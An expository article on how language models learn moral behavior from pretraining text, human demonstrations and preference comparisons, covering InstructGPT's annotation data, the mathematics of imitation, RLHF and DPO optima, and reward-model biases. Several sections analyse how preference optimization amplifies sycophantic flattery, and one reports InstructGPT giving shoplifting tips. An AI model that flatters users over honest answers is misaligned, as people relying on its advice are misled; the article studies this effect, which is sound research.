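# Demonstrations and preference comparisons as sources of moral behavior in language models

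## From human text and human judgments to a trained model

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models, and people ask the assistants for advice, including advice about right and wrong. An assistant's moral behavior comes mostly from its training data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. The two most important kinds of human evidence in that data are text that the model learns to imitate and comparisons in which a person judges which of two answers to the same question is better. *Moral signal* means anything in the training data that marks conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, and a *channel* is one of these two ways for moral signal to reach a model.

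Suppose a user asks a language model whether it is fine to lie to a friend if the truth would hurt her. The model's reply depends on three stages of training, each of which uses a different kind of human input.

### One question, three stages

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text, much of it from the web and from books. This text records only what people wrote, for other people and for their own reasons. It might include a forum post complaining about a friend who lied, a novel in which a charming liar has the best lines, and a columnist's advice that white lies do no harm. The training objective is the same for all of them.

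The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the question about the friend, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example. When asked how to steal from a grocery store and get away with it, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 continued with more questions, including how to get away with murder and how to win back an ex-girlfriend.

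Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer prompts. A person reads the prompt and writes a good reply, called a demonstration. They might write that a kind word about a bad haircut is fine, but that a friend with a decision to make needs the truth. The developer then trains the model to reproduce demonstrations, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining but on a much smaller and cleaner set of text. As in pretraining, the model learns from text that people wrote, but the people who write demonstrations know a model will copy their writing.

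The last stage, preference optimization, is any training that moves the model toward the replies judges prefer. The model, rather than a person, now writes several replies to the question about the friend, perhaps a blunt one, one that approves of white lies, and one that only lists considerations. A judge, either a person or an AI system standing in for one, then makes a comparison by choosing the better of two replies. In the classic form of preference optimization, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any reply a numerical score. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score well. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs of replies. Both methods penalize the assistant for straying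 from the reference model, the model from which this stage starts.

### InstructGPT, where the human data are on record

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models from GPT-3 in this way. They are now obsolete as products, but they are still a useful example of the human side of the process because Ouyang and colleagues reported who did the work and how much of it there was.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to work on InstructGPT. The same team wrote the demonstrations, made the comparisons and graded the finished models, so a difference between the effects of the demonstrations and the comparisons is unlikely to come from using different people. OpenAI selected candidates who agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a soft cutoff of 75%. The researchers also graded the candidates' replies to sensitive prompts. Of the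 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, and about three quarters were under 35.

The demonstrations used for training covered 12,725 prompts, and the contractors had written almost nine in ten of those prompts. Half the demonstrations for the contractors' own prompts were 18 tokens or fewer, about a sentence. For the comparisons, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts, four fifths of which came from OpenAI's customers. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts, or more. Another 31,144 customer prompts had no human labels and were used only for reinforcement learning.

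Very little of this training data concerned morals. Annotators marked 0.3% of the demonstration prompts and 1.1% of the comparison prompts as requests for a moral judgment. The annotation was incomplete, but if those shares hold for the full training sets, about 40 demonstration prompts and 365 comparison prompts were such requests. InstructGPT's reply to a question like the one about the friend therefore presumably came from pretraining and from habits of answering learned on other topics.

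Two contractors who ranked the same answers agreed 72.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was 77.3% in a separate group that had produced none of the training data. These rates are respectable, since OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time on an earlier task of judging summaries. To save money, most comparisons went to only one contractor, and these figures suggest that about one in four recorded verdicts would have been different with another contractor. The reward models still learned preferences that the contractors shared. When the researchers trained reward models on the judgments of four fifths of the contractors, the models predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose judgments they had learned from.

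When comparing overall quality, judges preferred the final model's answers to the SFT model's about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues tested toxicity, truthfulness and bias automatically, and the table gives those results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. The last stage of the final InstructGPT's training included ordinary pretraining text to keep the model from losing skills. The column before the final InstructGPT's shows results for the same training without that text.

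| Test | GPT-3 | SFT model | RLHF, no pretraining text | Final InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no instruction (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, with a request to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, with a request to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
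| Winogender, gender bias (higher is less biased) | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs, social bias (higher is less biased) | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

The last stage did not reduce toxicity by default. It made the model more responsive to instructions, whether they asked for polite or toxic text. The model was about as polite as the SFT model when asked to be polite, and much more toxic when asked to be toxic. This fits the contractors' instructions, which were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while producing the training data. Accordingly, InstructGPT answered the question about the grocery store with tips for shoplifting. The SFT model's low default toxicity score may also be misleading. Human raters found its continuations the least plausible of all, and the researchers thought it might be producing very short or degenerate text.

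TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite answers based on common myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Training on demonstrations nearly doubled the share of true answers, but the share that were both true and informative hardly changed until the last stage of training. The size of that later increase is doubtful. The researchers thank two colleagues in their acknowledgments for pointing out that the automatic graders overstated the gains, and human graders found significant but small improvements over GPT-3.

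The bias tests use pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as one that calls a mechanic "he" and one that calls the mechanic "she", and measure how evenly a model splits its probability between them. The SFT model's split was much less even than GPT-3's, and the final model returned to GPT-3's level. These results are not enough to conclude that comparisons repaired damage from demonstrations, because about half of the recovery on both tests appears only in the version with pretraining text mixed in. The measure also reflects how certain a model is, whether or not it prefers the stereotyped sentence.

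The SFT model in the table went through the demonstrations 16 times, but reinforcement learning started from a model that had gone through them only twice, with a tenth of pretraining text mixed in. So in every row, the difference between the second column and the last does not cleanly measure what the comparisons added.

### Conduct and verdict

As a rough approximation, a model learns what people do by imitating demonstrations, and what people judge to be right from preference comparisons.

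Written text is full of moral judgments. Most lies between friends are never written about, and when one is, the writer is often complaining about it, confessing it or defending it. A model that learns to predict such text learns these judgments along with the descriptions of lies. Some web pages record judgments in a form close to preference comparisons. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) collected public data from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where users vote on each other's posts, and examples of Wikipedia vandalism that other editors had quickly reversed. They treated all of this data as a record of human preferences. Models first trained on it later needed fewer purpose-made comparisons to learn what judges prefer, including in tests on several sets of ethical questions.

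A demonstration is conduct only in a special sense, because it records how a contractor thinks an assistant ought to talk, which is already a kind of judgment. The contractor is also on their best behavior, writing for pay with the employer's instructions at hand, after passing a test of tact. Someone who tells a friend a white lie may still write a careful paragraph the next day about why honesty matters.

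Comparisons are also a limited source of moral judgment, because the judge evaluates answers rather than moral questions. The judge is a stranger to the user, usually a paid one, who picks between finished texts without having to give a reason and, in the case of InstructGPT, without seeing where the answer would be used. A judge who thinks lying to a friend is always wrong can still prefer a warm, well-organized defense of white lies to a curt sermon, and the record will show only which text the judge preferred. The employer's instructions also affect the choice. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while making the training data, then reversed that order when grading the finished models, because the instructions had changed. For borderline cases in the grading, OpenAI told them to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, which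 is a sensible question about service but only indirectly a moral one.

Demonstrations and comparisons still differ in two ways. First, a demonstration shows one thing to do, whereas a comparison also shows something to avoid, and Askell and colleagues give this as a reason to expect more from learning preferences than from imitating experts. Second, a person who writes a demonstration can include a thought that the model would never have produced, but a judge can only choose among the answers they are shown. If every draft about the friend is evasive, the judge picks the least evasive one, and it counts as good.

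### Model-written demonstrations and AI judges

By 2025 and 2026, models had replaced humans in many of these steps, including in the writing of open demonstration data. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the values that models express change over training, uses two sets of demonstrations chosen partly because they are so widely used. Alpaca is synthetic, and WildChat consists of real conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 replied to people's prompts. A model trained on WildChat therefore learns how GPT-3.5 handled people's questions and picks up some of its habits.

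Developers also have models write many candidate answers and keep the best as demonstrations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics (written lists of criteria for a good answer), describes supervised fine-tuning as choosing the best candidates from a pool of model-generated responses. In *RubricHub* (2026), several models answer the same prompt, and a scoring function adds up the weights of the criteria that each answer meets. Answers below a threshold are discarded, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the demonstration. For the question about the friend, a rubric might score answers on whether they take her feelings seriously and how honest they are. Whoever wrote the rubric has then judged what makes a good answer before the imitation starts, which further blurs the line between learning from demonstrations and learning from judgments. *RubricHub*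 then uses the same kind of score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

AI systems have also taken on some of the judging. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a method it calls Constitutional AI. A written set of principles, the constitution, guides an AI system that evaluates outputs, and in a first phase the model learns to criticize and revise its own answers by those principles. Fortune (2026) still described the constitution as central to this training when a new version came out in January 2026. In its announcement of that version, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the document to construct many kinds of synthetic training data, including responses in line with the constitution's values and "rankings of possible responses", which correspond to demonstrations and comparisons respectively. On this account, Claude models can both write the reply about the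 friend and decide which of several replies is best.

Language models write even some of the text that comes before the demonstrations. Anthropic says on its alignment research blog that it aligns Claude by training first on model-generated documents that fit the constitution, then on high-quality answers to difficult questions, and also through reinforcement learning in varied environments. This is one developer's description of its own practice, and others may do things differently, but the general direction is also visible in research. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preferences and rubrics are now the two dominant forms of training feedback in areas where no automatic check can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and advice about lying to a friend is surely one of those areas.

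People now write the principles that a model uses to write answers and choose between them, instead of doing both tasks themselves. The AI judge also depends on human writing, from which it learned what words like "honest" and "kind" mean. In the constitution, Anthropic says it expects Claude to reason with human concepts unless something steers it elsewhere, because Claude learned from so much human writing. An AI judge may well apply a principle more evenly than 40 contractors would, but its judgments also reflect what it learned in pretraining and fine-tuning, and if it misreads a principle, it can repeat the mistake in every ranking.

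Outsiders can't easily tell how far the replacement has gone. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from that summer, puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens and lists synthetic text and preference data among the contents. It describes the types of data in general terms but doesn't break them down by author. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment of the summary, criticizes Anthropic for describing its training data mostly at a high level. Anyone can look up how many prompts InstructGPT's contractors wrote and how often they agreed, but no comparable count is public for the models that people now ask about their friends.

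## What each training objective rewards

Training on demonstrations or preference comparisons adjusts the model to lower or raise a number called the objective. The objectives for demonstrations and for comparisons are both simple enough to work out what a model would do if training succeeded completely. Real training only approximates these end points, called optima, but they explain a good deal about which human failings each kind of data passes on.

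A hypothetical user asks an assistant whether their first novel is ready for publishers, and it isn't. An honest answer says so and explains what to fix, a flattering answer praises the book, and a cruel answer mocks it. Suppose that in a model's training text, people answer such questions honestly 60% of the time, flatteringly 30% and cruelly 10%.

### Imitation copies the proportions

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimize the same loss. For each recorded answer, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer, and training minimizes the average over the data:

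imitation loss = average of −log q(recorded answer | prompt)

Here q is the model's probability. A model writes one token at a time, so the log probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. A model that predicts tokens perfectly therefore also predicts answers perfectly.

A model that answers 60/30/10, like the people in the data, has an average loss of 0.90 (with natural logarithms). A better-behaved model that answers 90/9/1 has a lower loss on the honest records but a much higher loss on the others, and its average loss is 1.25. Further training would therefore move it toward 60/30/10. In general, the loss is a constant set by the data plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model, which measures how far the model's probability distribution is from the data's. The divergence is zero only when the model matches the data exactly,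 which here means being cruel to one novelist in ten.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives a similar example about facts. A language model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but it should not assert the misconception in half of its answers on the subject.

The model learns the proportions separately for each prompt. If all the cruel answers came from one forum, it would learn to be cruel mainly on prompts that resemble that forum, and a prompt that reads like a letter to a good editor might get a better answer than we would expect from the 60/30/10 split. The bare question about the novel contains few such cues, though.

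Supervised fine-tuning raises the proportion of good responses by changing the training data. If paid writers are honest 90% of the time and flatter the rest, a model that fits their data perfectly will also be honest 90% of the time and flatter the rest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of training on comparisons, identifies this as a weakness of demonstrations, since the objective pushes the model to put probability on all of them, including the poor ones.

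### From comparisons to scores

Preference optimization needs some way to turn choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often judges prefer one answer to the other:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero between two scores gives 50%, and large gaps give probabilities near 0 or 100%. To fit a reward model, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

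Suppose judges pick the flattering answer over the honest one 60% of the time, and the honest answer over the cruel one 95% of the time. The gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that judges pick one over the other. If the honest answer's score is set to zero, the flattering answer scores log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and the cruel answer scores −log(0.95/0.05) = −2.94. These scores also imply that judges would pick the flattering answer over the cruel one 97% of the time, even if no judge ever compared the two.

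The gaps between scores measure how consistently judges choose one response over another, not how strongly they prefer it. A 60% preference for flattery could come from judges who are all nearly indifferent, or from a majority who love flattery and a minority who hate it. Both cases produce the same scores, so they have the same effect on training.

### What preference optimization does with the scores

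The developer now looks for a model whose answers score well without straying far from the reference model. In symbols, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

The coefficient β sets the price of straying. This objective has an exact solution:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(r/β)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In the novel example, the reference model is the perfect imitator, which gives 60% to honesty, 30% to flattery and 10% to cruelty. When β is 1, the multipliers are 1 for honesty, 1.5 for flattery and 1/19 for cruelty. The products are 60, 45 and 0.53, which rescale to about 57%, 43% and 0.5%. When β is 0.2, each multiplier is raised to the fifth power. The multiplier for flattery rises to 7.6 and the one for cruelty falls to about one in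 2.5 million, so the probabilities become about 21%, 79% and 0%.

| Model | Honest | Flattering | Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (pure imitation) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 57% | 43% | 0.5% |
| β = 0.5 | 47% | 53% | 0.02% |
| β = 0.2 | 21% | 79% | practically 0 |
| No penalty | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Cruelty almost disappears even under the strongest penalty in the table, because judges nearly always reject it. Flattery grows more slowly, because judges only mildly prefer it, but it becomes dominant as β falls. At β = 0.2, the model flatters more often than the judges chose flattery, so optimization has amplified that preference.

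Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, offer a helpful way to read the formula. The reference model is a prior belief about how to answer, and exp(r/β) is evidence that updates it. On this reading, β = 0.2 amounts to counting the judges' evidence five times. Korbak and colleagues also point out that the collapse in the last row of the table doesn't depend on a faulty reward. Without the penalty, the best a model can do is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, and that holds even if the scores capture human preferences perfectly. (Some papers define β the other way up, so that a large β means strong optimization.)

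The formula also links the two channels. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that the change in any behavior depends on its covariance with the exponential weight on reward across the reference model's answers. For a behavior that an answer either has or lacks, such as flattery, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behavior's share in the reference model. If the reference model flattered 1% of the time and was honest 89% of the time, β = 0.2 would raise flattery to 8% rather than 79%, which is still a large, eightfold increase. If the reference model never flattered, the judges' bias could not increase flattery. Cleaner text and better demonstrations can therefore limit the damage from biased judges.

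Their analysis also covers the case where some flattery is worse than the rest. Suppose judges reject one flattering answer in ten 99% of the time because the praise is absurd, and still prefer the other nine to honest answers 60% of the time. Flattery would still win 54% of its comparisons with honesty, but its average score would now be slightly below honesty's. Under a very strong penalty, the direction of the change depends on the average score, so the ratio of flattering to honest answers would fall slightly. As the penalty weakens, the highest-scoring answers count for more. At β = 0.2, the absurd praise is gone, and 77% of all answers are plausible flattery that judges fail to notice or don't mind.

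### How closely real models follow the formula

Shapira and colleagues note that their results assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, and neither holds in practice. In the exact optimum, two equally good wordings of the same answer keep their relative proportions, because they have the same multiplier. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that real networks lose this variety when β is small and they can't represent the exact optimum. Training is then limited to the distributions the network can represent, and when β is small enough, an advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the reference model. Training therefore favors a model that repeats a few safe, high-scoring answers (mode collapse) over one that keeps the reference model's range.

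In most measurements, preference optimization reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's findings that supervised fine-tuning preserves diversity while DPO reduces it, and that after alignment, 40 to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers with only one meaning. The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is less consistent. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that Jang and colleagues asked models to draw at random from a distribution and found that the models collapsed to one answer, more so after every stage of post-training. Drawing at random is a different task from answering a question, so both findings may be right. But a finished model may not keep exactly the 60/30/10 split it learned through imitation.

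### Reaching the same optimum without a reward model

RLHF first fits the scores and then runs reinforcement learning on them. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimum also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

r = β × log(new probability / reference probability) + c

where c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Calculating c would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so c cancels:

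P(a beats b) = sigmoid(β × [log(new(a)/ref(a)) − log(new(b)/ref(b))])

Everything on the right side of the equation comes from the model in training and the frozen reference model. DPO adjusts the model until this expression fits the recorded choices, so it doesn't need a reward model. The novel example confirms that the two methods give the same result. With β = 1, flattery rises from 30% to 42.6%, a factor of 1.42, while honesty falls from 60% to 56.9%, a factor of 0.95. The first factor is 1.5 times the second, which gives odds of three to two, equivalent to the judges' 60%.

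Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the current model ranks the pair wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The weighting also explains why training stops short of pure flattery. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an honest one in 60 of 100 comparisons. At the optimum, each of those 60 updates has a weight of 0.4 and each of the other 40 has a weight of 0.6, so both sides total 24 and cancel.

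In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO worked at least as well as RLHF for controlling sentiment, summarizing and dialogue. For moral behavior, the main point is that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. Switching from RLHF to DPO changes the procedure and perhaps the side effects, but the judges' taste for flattery affects the optimum in the same way.

### Whether an imitator can surpass its source

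If imitation copies the data, it seems that even a perfect imitator can't do better than the people it imitates. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use this to argue for learning from human evaluations instead. They do allow that a machine can improve on its source by smoothing out inconsistencies in human behavior.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes both the claim and the exception. In its setting, a model learns from several experts' answers to the same questions. The ideal imitator's answers are the average of the experts' answers, so its average quality equals theirs and it can't beat the best of them. Suppose the data on the novel came from ten writers, of whom six are always honest, three always flatter and one is always cruel. The imitator would be honest 60% of the time, flattering 30% and cruel 10%, which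 makes it worse than the six honest writers.

This proof assumes that the model draws its answers with exactly the probabilities it learned. But developers often lower the sampling temperature, which makes likely answers even more likely. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so after rescaling, 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperatures near zero, the model always gives the most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues show that sampling at low temperature works like a majority vote among the experts.

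A majority vote helps most when errors are scattered. With the ten writers above, a low-temperature imitator can at best match the six who are always honest. Suppose instead that all ten are honest about 60% of the time and lapse at random, one when tired, another when rushed. The honest answer to every question is then the most common one, and a low-temperature imitator is more reliable than any of the writers it learned from.

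The researchers tested this with chess. They trained small models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings, and capped the players' ratings in each training set. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The improvement came mostly from large gains in a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players choose reasonable moves until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

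The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data lacked diversity, and moves in common positions did vary less in the 1500 set than in the other two. They say that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Players at the 1500 level share the errors that remain, so a vote can't remove them. They also say that their results give no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert couldn't. A later paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes this canceling of errors from two other ways to surpass a source: selecting the right expert for each question and generalizing beyond what any expert knew. It again finds that diverse data helps.

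Moral failings are often shared, and sampling at a low temperature makes a model show shared failings more often. If most of the text about first novels came from the novelists' friends, it might be 30% honest, 60% flattering and 10% cruel. A model trained on that text and sampled at a temperature of 0.5 would be honest 20% of the time, flattering 78% and cruel 2%, so it would flatter more than its sources do. Sampling at this temperature gives exactly the same result as preference optimization with β = 1 and the logarithm of the model's own probability as the reward, so more probable responses get a higher reward. It would therefore reduce occasional bad temper, but make things worse where most people are afraid to tell a friend the truth.

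### The same limit for judges

Judges' errors also cancel when they are independent. Suppose every judge prefers the honest answer but picks the flattering one by mistake 40% of the time. The honest answer then wins 60% of the comparisons, and with β = 0.2 the trained model answers honestly 94% of the time, so it errs far less often than the judges.

But the same calculation gave 79% flattery when the two answers were swapped. We can't tell from a record of choices whether the 40% who disagreed with the majority were wrong or right. Hiring more judges of the same kind would make the estimate of the 60% more precise, but it wouldn't change which answer most judges prefer. Imitation at low temperature amplifies what most people do, while preference optimization amplifies what most judges approve of, so whether comparisons are better than demonstrations depends on whether people judge better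 than they behave.

Preference comparisons may teach a model to behave better than the people who write its demonstrations. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it, and a reader can recognize a kind and truthful letter that she couldn't have written herself. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* supports the assumption for summaries, as judges preferred those from models trained on comparisons to the human-written ones in the dataset. Longer summaries explain about a third of the gap between these models and purely supervised ones at 6.7 billion parameters.

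Moral questions are a harder case. Leike and colleagues exempt yes-or-no questions from their assumption that evaluation is easier than producing an answer, since a judge who can tell whether "yes" is correct could have answered the question. "May I read my daughter's diary?" is one such question. They argue that evaluation is easier again if the user also wants an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than writing one. That seems right for mathematical proofs but is less clear for ethics, where a well-written defense of the wrong answer may persuade a judge and flattery directly affects the judge's opinion.

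### What each kind of data leaves out

A demonstration does not rank the other possible answers. Suppose every demonstration about the novel is honest, and two models each answer honestly 90% of the time. The first flatters the other 10% of the time, and the second is cruel. Both have the same loss, −log 0.9, or about 0.11. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes the same problem in summarization, where the objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones.

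More demonstrations don't solve this. Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), who worked on simulated robots, note in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* that even unlimited expert data can't rank all possible behaviors, whereas comparisons can in principle. Inferring the expert's goals from demonstrations has a similar weakness because, as Leike and colleagues point out, any behavior is consistent with a reward of zero for everything. But it takes a great many comparisons to pin down a reward, so Sikchi and colleagues combine the two kinds of data.

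A preference comparison ranks only the answers the judge saw, and the scores fitted to comparisons are also relative. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy, so the scores can't show that all the answers were poor.

Suppose the best reply would be to ask for the first chapter before giving any verdict. If the reference model gives this reply a probability of zero, its probability at the optimum is also zero, however much judges would have liked it, because the formula multiplies the reference model's probability. More realistically, the reference model might occasionally give such a reply without any judge ever seeing it. The reward model's score for it would then depend only on training on other answers and other prompts.

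Some of what fills these gaps comes from pretraining, because developers usually build a reward model out of a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Two of them came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". The difference between the two families reappeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, and it was hard to remove with more comparisons. They traced it to the probabilities that the two base models gave such words before any training on comparisons.

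## What models absorb from the text people write

The preferences for "Love" and "Freedom" that Christian and colleagues found in reward models go back to pretraining, when Gemma and Llama learned to predict text. That text contains moral information in several forms. A news report about a burglary records what someone did, and the comments below it show what readers think. A crime novel shows how a burglar, a detective and a priest each talk and act, and a model has to learn how all three do so to predict the novel well.

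A base model can therefore continue a sermon or a threat, depending largely on the prompt. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, report figures for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a public set of 100,000 sentence openings. The model wrote several continuations of each opening, and a classifier scored them for toxicity. At least one continuation was toxic for 87% of the toxic openings and for 47% of the harmless ones. With no opening, the rate was 31%.

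### Moral knowledge before fine-tuning

Schramowski and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model also picks up the moral verdicts in its training text. They studied BERT, an early Google model trained mostly on English books and Wikipedia. BERT can turn a sentence into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that serve as the coordinates of a point. The researchers put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and computed the embeddings. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the points spread out most. Bad actions lay toward one end and good actions toward the other. The position of any new phrase along this direction is its moral score, scaled so that "killing people" gets −1.

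To compare these scores with human opinion, the researchers asked 29 students and 234 people online the same questions. A human score of 1 means that everyone answered "yes, I should", and −1 means that everyone answered "no".

| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
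| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

Across all the questions, the scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online participants' answers. In a separate dataset of 966 pairs of similar statements, the more acceptable statement scored higher in 84% of pairs. One pair compared shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person. But BERT gave eating meat almost the same score as eating humans, and it gave helping old people only a middling score.

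The method has weaknesses too. The moral direction accounts for only about a quarter of the variation among the embeddings. The researchers chose the verbs because earlier work had marked them as good, bad or neutral, and with random verbs the correlation with human scores was moderate at best. The embeddings came from SBERT, a version of BERT with extra training in comparing sentences. That training didn't use moral labels, but the result still isn't strictly about a model that has only been pretrained.

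Newer studies look inside base models. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) follows OLMo-2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, through its first 36,000 training steps. At each of 37 checkpoints, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) was tested on separating sentences by their moral content. It could separate sentences that differed in one morally loaded word by step 1,000, and sentences whose moral meaning depended on how the words combined by about step 5,000. In the finished base model, a probe trained on three kinds of sentence construction scored 0.85 on a fourth, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.60.

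Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined base and fine-tuned versions of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They looked for the five concerns that one theory in moral psychology treats as basic: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each concern had its own direction in the models' internal activity, and these directions separated Reddit posts much as human readers had labeled them. The structure arose in pretraining, and later training changed parts of it. When the researchers pushed a model's activity along the direction for one concern, its answers about that concern shifted predictably. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also finds a stable arrangement of such directions in base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

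It is less clear that this knowledge is specifically moral. Liga and Yu (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, located the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that change a model's answer to a moral prompt. Removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. But the same heads mattered just as much for every other kind of normative judgment in the tests. The models may have a general sense of what people approve of, by whatever standard, and use it for moral judgments as well as others.

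We can't tell from any of this how a base model will behave. Writing a convincing villain requires knowing that cruelty is wrong, and the same knowledge helps a model predict what a priest would say.

### Common falsehoods

A model that copies text also copies the mistakes in it. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if the training objective rewards it for being likely in the training text. GPT-3 produced one when it warned that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, repeating what people often say. Its wrong answer to 1241 × 123 was a different kind of error, caused by learning too little from its data.

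TruthfulQA, one of the tests of InstructGPT mentioned earlier, checks for such answers. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would get wrong and discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without checking them against the model. Models' scores are therefore low partly by design. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access did so for 94%. Since "no comment" counts as true, Lin and colleagues also counted answers that were both true and informative, which made up 21% of the model's answers and 87% of the person's.

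Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Small models did better partly because they said so little. But larger models also did worse when choosing between fixed answers, where saying little could not help. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on those questions, so the format did not cause their errors. The most likely explanation is that larger models had learned the text more accurately, including its myths.

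These results come from older models, most of which had little or no training after pretraining. Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to help more than size, and InstructGPT's results also suggested this, although its automatic graders overstated the gains. The size trend is therefore a poor guide to current assistants, which get much more training after pretraining. A high score today would also be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and may have been in newer models' pretraining data. The underlying cause remains, though, because pretraining still rewards a model for repeating a myth wherever people usually repeat it.

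Some of the falsehoods came from fiction. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 which rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, its answer was the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories.

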